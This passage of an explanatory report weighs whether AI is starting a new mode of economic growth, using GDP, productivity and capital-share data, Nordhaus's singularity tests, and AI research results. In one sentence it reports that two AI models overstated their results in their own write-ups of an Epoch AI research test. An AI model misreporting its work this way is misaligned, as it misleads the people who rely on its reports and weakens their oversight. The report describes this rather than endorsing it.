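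Land and energy set firmer limits. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold, or six doublings. At 30% a year, that would take 16 years. Growth could be explosive under these limits, but the new mode would end after fewer doublings than foraging, farming or industry unless people learned to produce more from the same land.

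Building the machines takes time as well. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that 30% growth isn't far outside experience, because China has sustained about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. Hammond answers that China was catching up from a low base. Erdil and Besiroglu rate physical limits, regulation and slow automation as each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson, in an earlier report for Coefficient Giving, put the odds of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He combined a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows.

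| Criterion | What machine intelligence would have to do | Verdict in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Step change in doubling time | Take over nearly all work while computers keep getting cheaper | Yes for a tenfold step; a 60-fold step needs stronger assumptions |
| New way of producing innovations | Replace the research process in many fields, including practical work | Yes if it replaces researchers; no if it remains a tool |
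| New way of spreading innovations | Copy practical know-how as easily as software | Partly; emulations would come closer than trained systems |
| New feedback loop | Turn output into more workers and researchers across the economy | Yes with full automation; acceleration depends on λ, β and the remaining weak links |

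## How AI measures up to the criteria by late 2026

### Growth and productivity

The world economy is growing no faster than usual. The International Monetary Fund expects growth to slow from 3.5% to 3.1% in 2026 and recover to 3.4% in 2027, the Associated Press reported in October. War in the Middle East explains some of the slowdown. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the Fund's estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, took about 0.3 percentage points off growth. Without the closure, growth would be about 3.4%, and the economy would still take about 20 years to double.

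The latest figures for the United States look better. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates vary widely. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The Fund expects growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

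Productivity figures have the same problem. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, by the first estimate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but by only 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the year to that quarter, nonfarm productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is above the 1.6% average since 2007 but below the 2.3% average of the six decades before that.

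Economists disagree about what the 2025 figures show. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth that year at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and saw the start of a take-off. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he based this on weak job growth and healthy output growth, which was then on course for 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The first official figure for that quarter was 1.4%, and Brown's chart now shows 0.2%, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, written after the first official figure, estimated productivity growth of 1.9% for the year, slightly below the long-run average.

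The same article estimates how much AI contributed. The share of American working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Studies in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by 15% to 30% where people use it. Multiplying the two gives

1.6 × 0.15 to 0.30 = about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points

of extra productivity growth. The Economist considers this too generous, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively. The calculation also describes a rise in level. If people used AI in every working hour with the same benefit, output per hour would end up 15% to 30% higher, which is worth 7 to 13 years of growth at 2%. Growth would then return to its old rate unless AI itself kept improving or changed how people innovate.

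A larger part of recent growth comes from building the machines. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that spending on data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which The Economist also cites, found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment. The boom continued in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

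However, investment figures overstate what this spending adds to American output. When a company buys an imported chip, statisticians add it to investment and subtract it as an import. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that surging chip imports held back growth in the third quarter, and that data centres were crowding out home building.

Even the optimistic official scenarios stay well within the industrial mode. If AI investment pays off well, world output will be 0.6% higher by 2029 than in the IMF's main forecast, according to an IMF scenario reported in the China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That is an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year for three years, enough to shorten the world economy's doubling time by about one year. The OECD is more optimistic. Its 2026 projections, which Conversable Economist summarises,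 have AI adding between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in seven rich economies over the next decade. At the top of that range, US growth would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, and output would double in 19 years instead of 30.

AI has therefore not met the step-change criterion so far. It is not yet possible to test whether a step has begun, because a slow start would look like ordinary variation. Several years of world growth above 10%, the threshold Erdil suggests, would change this conclusion. An earlier sign would be several years of US productivity growth above 3%, in a measure that excludes the investment boom. Neither measure would capture everything, because GDP counts new goods poorly.

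### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Growth could also stay ordinary while the economy changes in ways that lead to faster growth later. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) proposed six tests for such changes. Nordhaus defines a singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year because computers can replace labour throughout the economy.

In his model, output comes from labour and from information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. What happens depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and takes a growing share of income. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. The ratio of capital's income to labour's then grows at the rate

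(1 − 1/σ) × (growth of effective capital − growth of labour)

where effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality.

Suppose effective capital grows 10 percentage points faster than labour. With a σ of 1.25, the ratio grows by 2% a year, and capital's share takes about 90 years to rise from 40% to 80%. With a σ of 2, it takes 36 years. In Nordhaus's own simulation, which uses a σ of 1.25 and lets investment respond to growth, the economy takes off after about 70 years. Once capital does nearly all the work, output grows at the rate

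h + s·(Y/K)

Here h is the yearly improvement in capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Since Y/K grows at rate h, growth keeps speeding up. If h is 10% and s × Y/K starts at 5%, growth is 15% at first and 60% after 23 years.

Nordhaus applied the tests to American data up to about 2015. The most recent application is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of the tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. These were its results on 1 July 2026 for the tests it shares with Nordhaus:

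| Nordhaus's test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour substitute easily (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
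| Official figures are missing productivity growth | Negative | Dropped: no regular estimates |

Nordhaus did not take either positive result as a sign that a singularity was close. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. These are straight-line projections, though, and the timing in the model depends heavily on σ, which Nordhaus could not distinguish from 1.

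Of Stanford's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." One of the mild ratings is for real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save.

To classify an indicator, the lab fits a model to data from before 2020 and simulates what would have followed if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. A one-year average above 95% of the simulations is strong evidence, and one above 80% is mild evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would reach at least the mild category by chance. Six did, but the indicators are related and tend to move together.

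The baseline matters more because the simulations stay at the 2010 level, so an old trend that continues will eventually count as evidence. Both strong results, for capital's share and for software and research as a share of business assets, come from old upward trends of this kind. The lab counts persistence deliberately, since a transformation could consist of such trends continuing. But these trends began long before present AI systems existed, so they are poor evidence that AI has started a transformation. The results are neutral for output growth and both measures of productivity growth, where a new mode would eventually have to appear.

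### AI systems as researchers

The most impressive evidence that AI could be a new way of producing innovations comes from mathematics. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. In early December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which a team of AI agents had produced under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

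These results show that AI can now produce new knowledge at the highest level in at least one field. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check a proof and a system can try many approaches without building anything, whereas an improved battery or building method has to work in the physical world. Unless other fields can use the same method, a new way of doing mathematics may, like hybrid corn breeding, transform only a very small part of the economy.

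AI research comes closer to a practical test of the criteria. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its system Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It does not measure how much faster the work went.

The earlier formula for partial automation, 1/f² with f as the share of tasks left to people, gives an upper bound. If Claude had fully taken over 26% of the tasks, research effort would rise by a factor of

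1 / 0.74² = 1.8

This would be a large gain for one company, but one from a very good tool. People would still limit the pace.

The economist Philip Trammell expects the effects of automation to arrive later, and then more suddenly, than a count of automated tasks would suggest, because automating one task may save no time until AI can do the next one too. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, he describes a colleague who has to write an email explaining a problem and then discuss it on a call. An AI system could write the email, but she would have to study it before the call, so writing it herself is quicker.

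In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI also tested whether AI can invent something new in its own field. It asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

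The test covers a single method, and AI is improving so quickly that an October result for older models may soon be out of date. Still, it separates leading familiar research, such as running experiments and fixing code, from finding the ideas that make the research worthwhile. Anthropic's estimate combines the two, but a system can do a great deal of the first before it can do the second.

AI therefore partly meets this criterion. It has changed how people produce new results in mathematics and software, but not yet in the economy as a whole, where Stanford's lab finds no break in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain). This assessment would change if AI systems regularly matched human inventions they had never seen, in several fields that include physical work, and if productivity in those fields then grew faster. The comparison would have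 to account for research spending, because more money alone could produce more discoveries. Wiseman reports that US investment in research and development was growing at an annual rate of 7.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

### The spread of AI and spread through AI

AI has spread very quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for its chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. Countries took more than 40 years on average to adopt the technologies that Comin and his co-authors studied. But those lags were already getting shorter, and a chatbot needs only a phone or computer, which most users already own.

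Use at work is less widespread and often shallow. One survey that The Economist cites found that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Another put the figure at 36%. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. A study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others found that executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and that nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity.

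Comin and Mestieri found that other recent technologies also arrived quickly in many countries but were used lightly there. AI production is even more concentrated than AI use. China and the United States account for 57% of the data centres built since 2024, according to the China Securities Journal.

Firms also differ in how ready they are to use AI. A study by Alexander Bick and others, which Conversable Economist describes, found that companies and countries with better personnel management tend to use AI more. Good managers may adopt AI sooner, or something else, such as firm size, may explain both good management and AI use. Either way, a company can buy the same software as its best-run competitor without learning to work the same way. Similarly, electricity brought factories its largest gains only after owners redesigned their buildings around it.

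None of this shows that AI helps other innovations spread, as the criterion requires. Telephones and the internet also gained users quickly, and neither started a new mode. AI could plausibly do more than they did to spread innovations. According to OpenAI's data, people at work use its models mostly for writing and finding information, and someone who asks how to apply an unfamiliar technique may learn it without meeting an expert. But a large number of such questions doesn't show that farmers adopt better seeds sooner or that hospitals take up new procedures faster.

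The methods Comin and his colleagues used cannot yet test AI's effect on adoption lags, because an adoption curve takes years or decades to flatten. A quicker test would follow a new technique unrelated to AI, such as a surgical procedure, through similar workplaces with and without good access to AI. The technique must be unrelated because greater use of AI alone would not show that AI spreads other innovations. If the workplaces with AI adopted the technique in half the time, and the same happened with many other techniques, AI would begin to look like a new way of spreading innovations.

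### How far AI output raises AI inputs

Parts of a feedback loop already exist inside the AI industry. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The code helps build later versions of Claude, so one generation of AI is an input to the next.

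But 45 times as much code does not mean progress 45 times as fast. Some of the code does work nobody would previously have thought worth doing, and engineers still direct and review it. Trammell also points out that research can't be divided among helpers without limit. However many engineers work on improving an assembly line, they can only improve it so much in five minutes. Larger AI systems might partly avoid this problem, because a single system could keep track of a whole project that a team of people would have to coordinate.

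AI contributes to hardware too. Google has used an AI system to lay out parts of its AI chips since 2020. The new result on matrix multiplication could in principle help, since training an AI system is largely matrix multiplication. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is about a third of n^2.37. But the exponent leaves out the constant factor in each method's running time, and the earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 were never practical, so the proof alone doesn't make any chip faster. Turning a better design into computing power still takes factories, power plants and specialised machines.

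For the loop to sustain itself, AI would have to earn enough to pay for the next round of computers, and this is the largest part still missing. Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, counted a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Even if all of it counted as American output, that would be about 0.3% of the $32 trillion US economy, so doubling it in a year would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth. The Fund says much of the present investment depends instead on expected future returns, and warns that it could fall sharply if profits disappoint. The Associated Press notes that some of it also relies on borrowing.

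People also remain essential outside the AI companies. The building boom has increased demand for skilled workers, construction, land and electricity, and none of these can grow as fast as orders for chips. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab traces each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain to find how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making the product, and everything needed to make it, without labour. For electronics, the industry that makes computers, the lab finds that capital's share is flat or falling slightly.

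AI therefore meets the feedback criterion only partly, within one industry and with people at many points in the loop. A sustained rise in capital's share of electronics would be good evidence that the loop was closing, as would AI companies paying for most of their new computers from what they earn.

Another possible sign is that new machines produce more for each dollar spent on them. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) finds that no technology in the postwar American record, including computers and the internet, did this. Each made capital cheaper relative to output, which kept investment going, but did not make a dollar of capital produce more. In the paper's model, if the productivity of new capital rose by just 1% a year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital. According to the paper, official data should show whether AI has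 this effect within one such lifetime of its large-scale use, which probably means the late 2030s.
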